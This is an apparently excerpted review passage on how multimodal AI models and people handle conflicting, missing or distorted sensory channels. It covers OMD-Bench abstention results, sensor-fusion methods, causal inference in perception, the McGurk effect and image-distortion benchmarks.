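The "human" abstention figures in OMD-Bench come from an annotation procedure. Annotators examined each channel separately, chose what it showed from the list of 27 anchors, and looked up the matching answer in a key. If one option had more support than the others, it was the correct answer; otherwise, the correct response was to abstain. Because this was not a timed perception test, the figures do not measure how people weigh conflicting senses in the moment.

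By this standard, a model should abstain on about 98 per cent of items with all three channels replaced and almost never on the rest. No model came close to doing both. Gemini 2.0 abstained on 81.4 per cent of the fully replaced items, but also on 43.8 per cent of those with one correct channel left. VideoLLaMA2 abstained on only 14.9 per cent of the fully replaced items and on 5.0 per cent of those with one correct channel.

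Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that models abstain too often when two channels are wrong. That criticism is weaker than it looks, because the team draws each replacement separately. The video, audio and text may therefore show three different things, and nothing in the recordings marks one of them as correct. The question and its options probably help the model somewhat, since the original anchor's answer is always among the options.

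A further test supports this. Removing the answer options lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models from about 90 to 66 per cent on items with every channel intact, but from about 66 to 6 per cent on items with two channels replaced. Text also lost its advantage on the items with two channels replaced, where accuracy was lowest, between 0.8 and 4.3 per cent, when only the text was right. A careful person who saw a dog, heard a bell and read about thunder might well decline to answer too.

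Failing to abstain when every channel is wrong is harder to justify. The models' confidence also hardly reflected the problem. With all three channels replaced, mean confidence ranged from 68.1 to 96.9 per cent across the eight models for which the team could measure it. Some of that was confidence in abstaining, the correct response. But Gemini 2.5, whose mean confidence was 96.9 per cent, responded correctly only 60.0 per cent of the time.

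When the team also asked the models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), mean accuracy rose from 81.2 to 85.1 per cent with one channel replaced and from 61.6 to 65.7 per cent with two, but fell from 52.6 to 45.8 per cent with all three. In that last condition, Gemini 2.0's share of correct responses fell from 81.8 to 53.0 per cent, while that of the reasoning version of Qwen rose from 61.4 to 69.0 per cent.

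Chain-of-thought brought the abstention rates of eight of the ten models closer to the annotators' standard, but the improvement can be misleading. Gemini 2.0's average distance from the standard shrank from 21.1 to 19.5 points because it abstained less in every condition, so it made fewer needless refusals but also answered more questions that had no valid answer. Confidence rose to nearly 100 per cent in six of the eight models, regardless of how many channels were wrong. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

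### Wrong channels and missing channels

A wrong channel can do more harm than a missing one because it can add evidence for a wrong answer as well as remove information. The average distance is 20.5 metres without the faulty sensor and 147 metres with it. A fused network can't always leave a channel out completely, though, because it usually receives zeros in place of the missing signal. Averaging 20, 21 and 0 gives 13.7 metres, which is still wrong but much closer than 147.

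Wang and Qin (2026), in *ReSUL*, measured both kinds of fault in a system that labels every pixel of a street scene using an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. The score compares the predicted and true areas of each category, dividing their overlap by the total area they cover together, and averages the result over nine categories. The table shows a standard network trained on clean pictures and the team's own system:

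| Input | Standard network | ReSUL |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras normal | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Thermal image off | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Thermal image badly displaced | 37.8 | 54.6 |
| Ordinary camera noisy | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary camera off | 49.7 | 51.2 |

The standard network scored 5.3 points lower without the thermal image and 19.6 points lower when the image was shifted by 16 per cent of its width and 8 per cent of its height. A shifted thermal image still contains sharp outlines of people and cars, but they are in the wrong places, and the input contains no obvious sign of the error.

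The noisy camera, by contrast, did less harm than no camera, because noise hides part of the scene without replacing it with something else. A faulty channel is therefore worse than a missing one when its content clearly points to a wrong answer, but may be better when some of the correct content survives.

ReSUL recovers content from a faulty channel where it can. It produces five predictions, including one without the thermal image, one without the ordinary camera and one with the thermal image moved back into alignment. Another network then mixes the predictions for each part of the scene, based on training that measured how much each one would have reduced the error there. In one set of training runs, removing the realigned prediction lowered the score for badly displaced images from 54.8 to 51.5, so repairing the channel worked better than only ignoring it. But the training included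 displaced thermal images, and the team has not yet tested the system on naturally occurring sensor faults.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports similar losses in leading systems that label 3D scenes from lidar and camera data. These systems lose 5 to 16 points when one sensor fails or drifts out of alignment. Mohan's own system estimates how uncertain the camera's features are and reduces their influence accordingly. When a sensor failed, it lost 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for a strong existing system.

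### Leaving channels out during training

The simplest way to prepare a network for a missing channel is to remove channels at random during training, a method known as channel dropout. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a roadside radio station that uses a camera, a lidar and a moving vehicle's GPS position to choose which of 64 narrow beams will reach the vehicle.

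In the main setting, each training example had a 15 per cent chance of losing one channel, chosen at random, so each channel was missing from about 5 per cent of examples. The team replaced the whole channel with zeros and left the right answer unchanged. A network that relies mostly on the camera does badly on examples without camera data, so training strengthens its use of the lidar and GPS. The team also trained each channel's part of the network to make its own prediction, so that the parts handling weaker channels would keep learning.

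Training with dropout did not reduce accuracy on clean data. The network chose the best beam 50 per cent of the time with dropout and 48 per cent without it, and the best beam was among its top three choices 87 per cent of the time either way. When sensors failed, the model trained with both methods still performed well, while a model trained with neither got much worse.

In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of record to predict whether hospital patients would die within 48 hours. Training with missing records raised the average AUROC from 78.6 to 81.2 across all 14 ways in which one or more kinds could be missing.

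Channel dropout mainly teaches a network to handle missing channels. A block of zeros is easy to recognise, but a displaced image or a plausible description of the wrong object is harder to detect. Hosseini and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which half the examples were clean, 20 per cent had one damaged channel, 20 per cent had one missing channel and 10 per cent had one of each. The damage included fog on the camera image and a GPS position that had stopped updating. This training covers more faults, but engineers still have to anticipate them.

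### Learning how much weight a channel deserves

A network can also estimate each channel's reliability from the input itself. In the method of Palo and colleagues, channel m supplies an estimate μₘ and a precision τₘ, which is high when the channel's own estimate has little uncertainty. A small network adds a reliability weight rₘ between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is

μ = Σ rₘτₘμₘ / (τ₀ + Σ rₘτₘ)

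where τ₀ is a constant that pulls the result towards zero when there is little evidence. A missing channel simply drops out of both sums.

If τ₀ is left out and the three distance sensors have the same precision, the estimate is again 147 metres when all the reliability weights are 1. Lowering the third sensor's weight to 0.1 gives 38.6 metres, and 0.01 gives 22.4 metres. With a fault this large, that weight has to be almost zero before the estimate is usable.

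Nothing in the formula ensures that the network finds the right weights. The team tested this with a second task, detecting an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The training data contained no damaged inputs. When the researchers gradually replaced the blood test results with random numbers, their mean weight correctly fell from 0.37 to 0.11. When they added noise to the ECG, its weight first fell from 0.45 to 0.36, but under the heaviest noise it rose to 0.51, higher than for a clean recording.

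Even so, the network did better with a noisy ECG than with none. Its AUROC was 75.8 with clean data, 74.5 with the heaviest ECG noise and 72.8 with no ECG. The unreliable weight is still a problem, because a fault that imitated a different heart condition could do more harm than random noise. The network was trained only to diagnose correctly from undamaged records, so it never had to learn to recognize damage.

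AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues (2025), in *RobustA*, base the weights on familiarity instead. Their system, which looks for violence and other unusual events in video with sound, gives a channel less weight the more its features differ from those of clean training data. When the researchers altered the contrast of every test video, an existing system's average precision fell from 78.4 to 52.5, while theirs fell from 80.0 to 69.2. Part of that advantage comes from another change, which was training one detector to work with either channel alone.

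Weighting by familiarity can identify fog, but not a clear recording of the wrong thing, such as those in OMD-Bench.

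## How do people respond when one sense contradicts the others?

When a ventriloquist speaks without moving their lips, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet's moving mouth, because sight is usually a better guide than hearing to where something is. In the laboratory version, experimenters flash a light in one place, play a sound in another, and ask people where the sound came from. People's answers shift towards the light, but by a smaller fraction of the distance when the light and sound are far apart, whereas an average with fixed weights would shift them by the same fraction at any distance.

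### Weighting each sense by its reliability

Suppose someone sees a flash at position x_V and hears a beep at position x_A, and both came from the same object. Each sense is noisy, with a typical error, or spread, of σ_V for vision and σ_A for hearing. The best estimate of the object's position weights each sense by one over its squared spread:

ŝ = (x_V/σ_V² + x_A/σ_A²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A²)

If vision gives 0 degrees with a spread of 1, and hearing gives 5 degrees with a spread of 4, the weights are 1 and 1/16. The estimate is 0.3125/1.0625, or about 0.3 degrees, so the sound seems to come from almost the same place as the light. The combined estimate has a spread of 0.97 degrees, slightly smaller than the spread for vision alone.

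Ernst and Banks made this rule famous in 2002 with an experiment on sight and touch. People judged an object's height more precisely when they could both see and feel it than with either sense alone, as Opoku-Baah, Schoenhaut and colleagues (2021) recount in *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*. The rule also predicts that vision loses its advantage when it is poor. If the flash in the example were blurred to a spread of 8 degrees, the estimate would be at 4 degrees, close to the sound. Opoku-Baah and colleagues describe an experiment that found this reversal. When the visual signal was weak enough, its perceived location shifted toward the sound.

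The rule assumes that both signals come from the same object, and it fails badly when they don't. If someone sees a parked car straight ahead and hears a horn 60 degrees to the right, the same weights place the horn at 3.5 degrees, almost at the parked car's position. The calculated uncertainty is also the same as when the signals were 5 degrees apart, because the formula for the combined spread doesn't include the distance between them.

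### Do the signals share a cause?

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) proposed a solution in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. In their model, the observer first works out how likely it is that the light and the sound share a cause. Let C = 1 stand for one cause and C = 2 for two separate causes, and let q be the probability of a shared cause before the observer sees or hears anything. Bayes' rule then gives

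P(C=1 | x_V, x_A) = q·p(x_V, x_A | C=1) / [q·p(x_V, x_A | C=1) + (1 − q)·p(x_V, x_A | C=2)]

The two likelihoods measure how well each explanation accounts for the signals:

p(x_V, x_A | C=1) = ∫ p(x_V | s) p(x_A | s) p(s) ds

p(x_V, x_A | C=2) = ∫ p(x_V | s) p(s) ds × ∫ p(x_A | s) p(s) ds

If the signals have one cause, both come from the same position s, so any gap between them must be due to noise. Noise can easily produce a small gap, but a large one would require an improbably large error. If the signals have two causes, each comes from its own position, so even a large gap can occur without a large error.

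The observer then makes two estimates of where the sound came from. One combines the senses as in the weighting rule, and the other uses hearing alone. The final answer averages them according to the probabilities:

ŝ_A = P(C=1) × ŝ_combined + P(C=2) × ŝ_hearing alone

Körding and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers. On average, vision had a spread of 2.14 degrees and hearing 9.2, and the starting probability of a shared cause was 0.28. People also expected things to be roughly straight ahead, with a spread of 12.3 degrees. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following results for a sound heard straight ahead and a light seen to one side:

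| Distance of light | Probability of shared cause | Shift of sound if always combined | Shift with causal inference | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 4.6° | 1.6° | 33% |
| 10° | 27% | 9.2° | 2.5° | 25% |
| 15° | 16% | 13.8° | 2.2° | 15% |
| 20° | 7% | 18.4° | 1.3° | 7% |
| 30° | 0.5% | 27.7° | 0.1° | 0.5% |

An observer who always combined the signals would perceive the sound as shifted by 92 per cent of the distance between them, however far apart they were. With causal inference, the shift grows at first as that distance increases, then shrinks almost to nothing.

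The odd-one-out network described earlier has a similar structure. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Rohe and Noppeney (2015) found signs that the brain also calculates both separate and combined estimates. They scanned five people's brains as they located lights and sounds. Activity in the early visual and auditory areas mostly matched the separate estimates. Further along, activity in the back part of a fold called the intraparietal sulcus matched the combined estimate. Activity in the front part of the fold matched the final weighted answer. But no area represented only one kind of estimate.

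### How well the model fits

Körding and colleagues tested 19 people with flashes and bursts of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds. Each could come from any of five positions up to 10 degrees either side of the centre, and people reported where they had seen the flash and where they had heard the noise. The causal inference model explained 97 per cent of the variance in the answers, with four parameters fitted to 250 data points. A model that always combined the senses explained 56 per cent.

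The evidence against always combining the senses is much stronger than the evidence against keeping them separate. In Rohe and Noppeney's experiment, causal inference explained 82.4 per cent of the variance, complete separation 79.1 per cent and constant combination 60.7 per cent. Complete separation does well because people in these experiments mostly kept the signals apart, but it can't explain why a nearby light shifts where people hear the sound.

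Causal inference also explains a strange result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and then reported whether it had come from the same place as a light. When they reported two places, they tended to point slightly away from the light, as if it had repelled the sound. Körding and colleagues showed that this can happen without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. The listener concludes that the two belong together if noise in the ear makes the sound seem further right, and that they are separate if it makes the sound seem further left. The "separate" trials are therefore mostly ones in which the sound already seemed too far left.

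In *The role of conflict processing in multisensory perception*, Marly, Yazdjian and Soto-Faraco (2023) repeated the basic experiment with two larger groups, of 55 and 49 people. People reported that the light and sound came from the same place on about 90 per cent of trials when they did, and almost never when the two were farthest apart. The sound's apparent position moved 65 per cent of the way to the light when they were 6 degrees apart, and 20 per cent when they were 24 degrees apart. In Körding's experiment, the shift fell from 38 per cent at 5 degrees to 25 per cent at 20.

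In degrees, though, the average shift did not shrink. It was 3.9 degrees when the sound and light were 6 degrees apart (65 per cent), and 4.8 degrees when they were 24 degrees apart (20 per cent). The table above shows a single trial in which noise has not moved either signal. Over many trials, noise sometimes makes a distant sound seem close to the light, which raises the average. Also, a distance of 24 degrees was possible only when the sound and light were at opposite ends of the row, so any habit of answering near the middle would count as a shift towards the light.

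People in the first group were slower to locate the sound when the light was somewhere else, taking 807 milliseconds on average instead of 731. They were still 29 milliseconds slower when they reported that the light and sound had come from the same place, so the conflict affected them even when they didn't report noticing it. The delay was longest when the light and sound were a moderate distance apart, where it is hardest to tell whether they belong together. The second group's brain waves showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to be statistically reliable.

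Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested the simple version of the model in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, giving 15 people 3,000 trials each. The usual assumptions failed even when people located a single light or sound, because their answers were much more precise straight ahead than to the sides. The model fitted far better once the researchers allowed for this and for a stronger expectation that things would be in the centre. Both senses were also noisier when people used them together, hearing by a factor of about 1.6, whereas the weighting rule normally assumes that each sense stays as precise as when it is used alone.

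It is also unclear how people use the probabilities. Averaging the two estimates fitted the data about as well as picking one at random, with each estimate's chance equal to its probability. Always picking the more probable one fitted worse. Earlier studies suggested that people combine what they see and feel of their own movement no matter how much the two disagree. But *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation* (de Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff, 2017) found evidence of causal inference for these senses too, and people seemed to tolerate less disagreement when the movement lasted longer.

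### The McGurk effect

Causal inference protects people from conflicts between their senses only when those conflicts are noticeable. In the McGurk effect, a video shows someone mouthing "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and many viewers hear "da". The lips move in time with the voice, which suggests a single speaker. The sound is clear enough that people would usually identify it correctly with their eyes shut, but the mismatched lip movements change what they hear.

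"Da" is a compromise between the spoken "ba" and the "ga" that the lips form. It sounds similar to "ba", and the mouth is open for it, as it is for "ga". The reverse pairing, a spoken "ga" with lips that form "ba", has little effect, and people report "ga" 96 per cent of the time. Knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it, and it works even when a man's voice accompanies a woman's face, according to Opoku-Baah and colleagues.

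The original 1976 study reported the McGurk effect in about 98 per cent of adults. However, *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect* notes that the 1976 recordings all came from one speaker, and that later work has found very large differences between recordings and between people. Some people hear the illusion every time and others never do. Differences between languages may matter less than researchers once thought. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) report in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers* that the two groups respond similarly, although earlier studies had found a weaker effect in Mandarin speakers.

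### The same videos, shown to a speech recogniser

AV-HuBERT is a neural network that recognises speech from both sound and lip movements. *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, January 2026) compared it with people. Each of 44 Spanish speakers saw one video, and the network processed 25. *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reported a larger comparison. It used recordings of eight speakers to test 100 people and 100 versions of AV-HuBERT, each made by adding a little random noise to some of the network's weights.

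| Response | People (Portillo López) | AV-HuBERT (Portillo López) | People (Ma and colleagues) | AV-HuBERT (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the sound ("ba") | 31.8% | 32% | 44% | 41% |
| Fused ("da" or similar) | 47.7% | 68% | 41% | 21% |
| Anything else | 20.5% | 0% | 15% | 38% |

Portillo López concludes that the network resists misleading lip movements about as well as people do but fuses the signals more often. The samples are too small to establish either claim. The network fused the signals in 17 of 25 trials, compared with 21 of 44 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a rate about 4 percentage points higher for people to one 41 points higher for the network. The network followed the sound in 8 of 25 trials, almost the same rate as people (14 of 44), but a true difference of 20 points in either direction would also fit the data.

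The paper also describes the network as more rigid, partly because three people answered "pa" and the network never did. Even if the network were as likely as people to answer "pa", there would be a 17 per cent chance of it never doing so in 25 trials. The comparison is also uneven because the human answers vary with both the person and the video, while the answers from the single network vary only with the video. The study does show that mismatched lip movements strongly affect AV-HuBERT, which answered "ba" in 24 of 25 trials when the lips matched the sound and in only 8 of 25 when they didn't.

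The larger study found the opposite on fusion, with AV-HuBERT fusing about half as often as people. It also found that the network's answers were just as varied as people's, starting with 18 speech sounds compared with 17. The two studies differed in language, recordings and scoring. Portillo López tracked the probabilities of three syllables, while Ma and colleagues let the network transcribe whatever it recognised.

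Both studies found that people and the network followed the sound at similar rates, but the larger one suggests that their errors differ. In 30 per cent of its responses, AV-HuBERT left out the first consonant and transcribed something like "ah", which people did only 3 per cent of the time. The network did the same for 58 per cent of the "ga" videos without sound, so Ma and colleagues suggest that "ah" is its reading of the lips. If so, the network often transcribed the misleading lip movements where people would have heard something between the two syllables.

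Training affects how much a network relies on the lips. In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, Grasse and Tata (2024) compared networks trained on clear speech with networks trained on noisy speech. The test used clear recordings of real words paired with mismatched lips, such as a spoken "mail" with lips forming "deal", which can combine into "nail". Every network trained on noisy speech gave more answers that matched the lips or the combined word. Reliability weighting would predict this reliance on the lips during training, because lips are more useful when the sound is poor, but it persisted when the sound was clear.

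Grasse and Tata trained their own small network with increasingly loud background chatter, and it relied more on the lips until the chatter was about three times as powerful as the speech. At ten times, the lips had no effect and the network always chose the spoken word, for reasons the researchers don't know.

They also tested 14 people, who chose the combined word more often than the networks did. But these people chose it 74.4 per cent of the time even when they heard the recordings without video. Many of their "McGurk" answers may therefore not have depended on seeing the lips, which makes the comparison with the networks hard to interpret.

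In newer language models that accept sound and video, vision can also override sound. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* that the models' middle layers encode what a sound is, but vision tends to suppress this information before it reaches the answer.

### When a sense stays wrong

People can also correct for a sense that keeps making the same error, a process called recalibration. Prism goggles, for example, shift everything the wearer sees to one side. Someone who puts them on and reaches for a cup misses it on that side, but becomes accurate after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss on the other side. These new errors show that practice has changed the link between seeing and reaching, since a wearer who had only learned to aim to one side deliberately could stop doing so. Goggles that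 turn the view upside down are much harder to get used to, but people who wear them for days learn to walk around and handle objects.

Hearing can recalibrate too. If a light repeatedly appears a fixed distance to one side of a sound, people later hear the sound on its own as shifted towards where the light was. In *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) report that this aftereffect is usually strongest for small or moderate distances. They suggest that recalibration is controlled by causal inference, the process of judging whether signals share a cause. A lasting gap between two signals means that one of the senses needs correcting only if the signals share a cause. This explanation fits the pattern, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that causal inference drives recalibration.

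Recalibration brings the senses into agreement but can make them less accurate. In the experiment with the light, hearing was accurate at first and became less so. When researchers shifted young barn owls' vision, the owls also adjusted their map of sounds to match what they saw. Outside feedback can prevent this, as when a prism wearer reaches for a cup and misses. In studies of people's sense of their own movement, sight and balance drifted towards each other when participants got no feedback on their accuracy. With feedback, both shifted together in whatever direction reduced the error.

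Recalibration can even happen by accident. Liu, Holland and colleagues placed loudspeakers within 15 degrees of the centre but showed lights up to 20 degrees away. Participants' answers fitted a model in which they had stretched their sense of sound location by a factor of about 1.4, close to the 1.33 needed to make the two ranges match.

People can also respond to a lasting conflict by relying on one sense at a time. In *Multisensory Perception of Contradictory Information in an Environment of Varying Reliability* (Nikouei Mahani, Sheybani and colleagues, 2017), a sound always came from 4 degrees to the left of a cloud of dots. The dots were sometimes tightly packed, which made their position easy to judge, and sometimes widely scattered. In the second half of the session, people's judgments moved towards the sound when the dots were scattered but stayed near the dots when they were tightly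 packed. This suggests that people had switched from combining the two senses to relying on the more reliable one on each trial, though the statistical evidence for the change was fairly weak. When the researchers added a displaced touch on the abdomen, the changes looked more like recalibration.

Most neural networks stop learning before anyone uses them. A network with fixed weights can still rely less on a channel that looks wrong in a particular picture, as odd-one-out fusion does, but it doesn't learn from repeated faults. If a bump knocks a car's thermal camera out of line, the network will keep misreading pictures in the same way unless the designers built in a correction, or an engineer notices the problem and realigns the camera or retrains the network.

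## Who recognises distorted pictures better, people or models?

In 2018, people recognised distorted pictures much better than neural networks. By 2025, the best networks had matched or overtaken people on most laboratory tests. Some of that improvement probably came from training on web pictures that contained blur and noise, but the best networks also do well on distortions that are rare on the web.

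### The human lead in 2018

For their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 answers from people, testing three to six observers on each of twelve distortions. Some distortions only changed the colours. Others blurred or rotated the picture, removed everything except fine detail, reduced the contrast or added noise. Three "eidolon" distortions displaced small parts of the picture until its outlines seemed to dissolve.

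Three well-known networks trained on ImageNet did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion tested, by a little for low contrast and for two distortions that alter the wave patterns making up a picture, and by more for the rest.

The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. The table shows accuracy at one medium strength of each distortion, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent:

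| Distortion | People | Network trained on clean pictures | Network trained on that distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.7% | – |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Scrambled wave patterns (phase noise) | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Only fine detail left | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |

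These new networks learned from only about a fifth of the usual ImageNet pictures. That may be why the one trained on clean pictures did much worse than people at low contrast, while the three well-known networks did only slightly worse.

Every specialised network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, so the networks' design did not prevent them from recognising distorted pictures. But the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2 per cent on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2 per cent on salt-and-pepper noise. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture at once scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the type of noise left out of their training.

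### Larger training sets

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and 17 tests. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people, who again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

The best models were now ahead of people on twelve of the tests, including noise, rotation, low contrast and all three eidolon tests. People still led on five: sketches, silhouettes, pictures reduced to their edges, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

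Averaged over all 17 tests, only two of the 52 models beat people. One was a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and compares every patch with the others. It was trained on 14 million pictures. The other was Noisy Student, a more conventional network trained on 300 million. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with text from the web, scored just below people.

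The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Transformers did better than conventional networks when both were trained on about a million pictures, but conventional networks trained on far more pictures did better still. Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations made them worse at handling random distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of these networks by 50 per cent.

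### Six stranger distortions

The usual test for models was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to 50,000 pictures, according to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance. Each corruption comes in five strengths. By 2025, models trained on web pictures averaged around 60 per cent accuracy or more, even at the higher strengths.

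Li and colleagues designed LAION-C as a harder replacement. Besides the mosaics and bent vertical lines described earlier, it includes "glitched" pictures with strips shifted sideways and misaligned colours. Two more distortions cover the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with small "stickers" cut from other photographs. The sixth distortion brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard.

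The team tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also accept text. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 students, who could earn a bonus for high scores. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths of each distortion. The "best model" is the best of the 16 vision models whose individual scores the team lists.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
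|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

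The best models were far ahead on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best person and the best model nearly tied on the other three distortions, where the gaps are smaller than the margin of error of five or six percentage points that comes from showing each person 300 pictures per distortion. People beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

Comparing the best person with the best model somewhat favours the models. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person in each row was the best of about six, while the best model was chosen from 58 vision models. The 55.2 per cent in the bottom row combines the scores of different people. But the best single model, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5 per cent across all six distortions, 20 points above the average person. ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, scored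 19.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models use what is left of the background, such as water around a boat, so their lead on the shapes and stickers may not mean that they are better at seeing the object. The stickers cover 66 per cent of the object at the weakest setting and 92 per cent at the strongest, and the shapes cover about as much. The vision models had also trained on ImageNet, the source of the test pictures, so they could have learned which backgrounds usually go with which objects. GPT-4o and Gemini, which the team did not give this extra training, scored well below the best vision model on both distortions, though still above the best person.

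### How much information was left?

A low score on LAION-C could mean that a distortion had destroyed the object beyond recovery. To check, Li and colleagues retrained one large transformer on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
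| Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

With the strongest vertical lines, the transformer's accuracy rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent, while its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The distorted pictures therefore contained much more usable information than people or the original models had extracted.

As in 2018, a network trained on a distortion easily beat people who hadn't been. Li and colleagues don't recommend this training for making models robust, and they think the retrained model probably relied on clues that people would not use. The students didn't practise on 336,000 pictures as the model did, so the experiment doesn't establish how well people could do with training.

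### Did the models only learn the test?

Newer models may have improved on blur and noise simply because web collections contain so much of both. The specialised networks of 2018 scored very high on the distortions they were trained on, but did not become robust in general.

Results on the two benchmarks partly support this explanation. Li and colleagues compared 40 models that all scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C. Many of them scored much lower on LAION-C, and their scores varied more. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks were similar but not identical (rank correlation 0.66), so some models that did well on familiar corruptions were weaker on strange ones.

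The distance measure mentioned earlier points the same way. It uses a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compares the averages and spreads of those numbers in two collections. With only one number per picture, the distance would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is a collection's average and σ its standard deviation. Two collections with averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would be 9 + 1 = 10 apart. LAION-C's distance of about 70 from the web pictures, against about 40 for ImageNet-C, suggests that its distortions are less familiar to models trained on the web.

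But the distance also depends on what the pictures show, and a collection of web pictures covers far more subjects than either test. Two collections can also have similar averages while individual pictures in one closely match pictures in the other. Photo mosaics and glitch art are both found online, so a model may have been trained on pictures that resemble two of the six distortions.

Li and colleagues also count the models' low scores as evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar, but this argument is weak because a familiar distortion can be hard too. The retraining experiment provides better evidence. If the transformer had already seen many pictures redrawn in bent vertical lines, retraining it on more of them would probably not have raised its accuracy from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent. Even before retraining, it was more accurate than the average person, who scored 43.6 per cent.

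In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of exposure by deleting every training picture that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's pictures do. They then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models did almost as well on robustness tests designed for ImageNet as models trained without the deletions, and far better than networks trained on ImageNet that matched them on ordinary pictures. Close matches between training and test pictures therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness on their own. The models may still have learned from less obvious examples that the similarity measure missed.

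Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that training a network on pictures changed in some ways can also help it recognise pictures changed in others. Three SimCLR networks, whose training included cropped, recoloured and blurred pictures, were unusually good at recognising noisy pictures and pictures reduced to fine detail. Ordinary networks trained with the same changes did just as well, so the improvement came from the changes rather than from SimCLR's way of learning without labels. Such transfer was rare among the networks of 2018.

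Exposure to the distortions probably explains a good part of the rise in scores on ImageNet-C. It does not explain the best results on LAION-C well, where models do about as well as people, or better, on distortions that neither is likely to have encountered often.

### How much practice do people need?

People might also owe their robustness to practice. Huber and colleagues tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who gave 23,474 answers. If robustness takes years of experience, young children should lose much more accuracy than adults as pictures become more distorted.

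Children aged four to six recognised fewer objects than adults, even in clear pictures, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Much of the difference between the groups came from particular objects. For example, the youngest children recognised 36 per cent of the clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults, but they were almost as good as adults at recognising aeroplanes. Robustness to distortion was largely in place by the age of five and hardly improved after nine.

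The children also seemed to need less data than the models. A network called SWAG was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training, counting repeats. The teenagers had seen at most 779 million by the estimates given earlier, about a ninth as many. Two networks trained on ImageNet had processed about as many pictures as four- to six-year-olds had seen on the higher estimates, but were 15 to 30 per cent less robust than those children.

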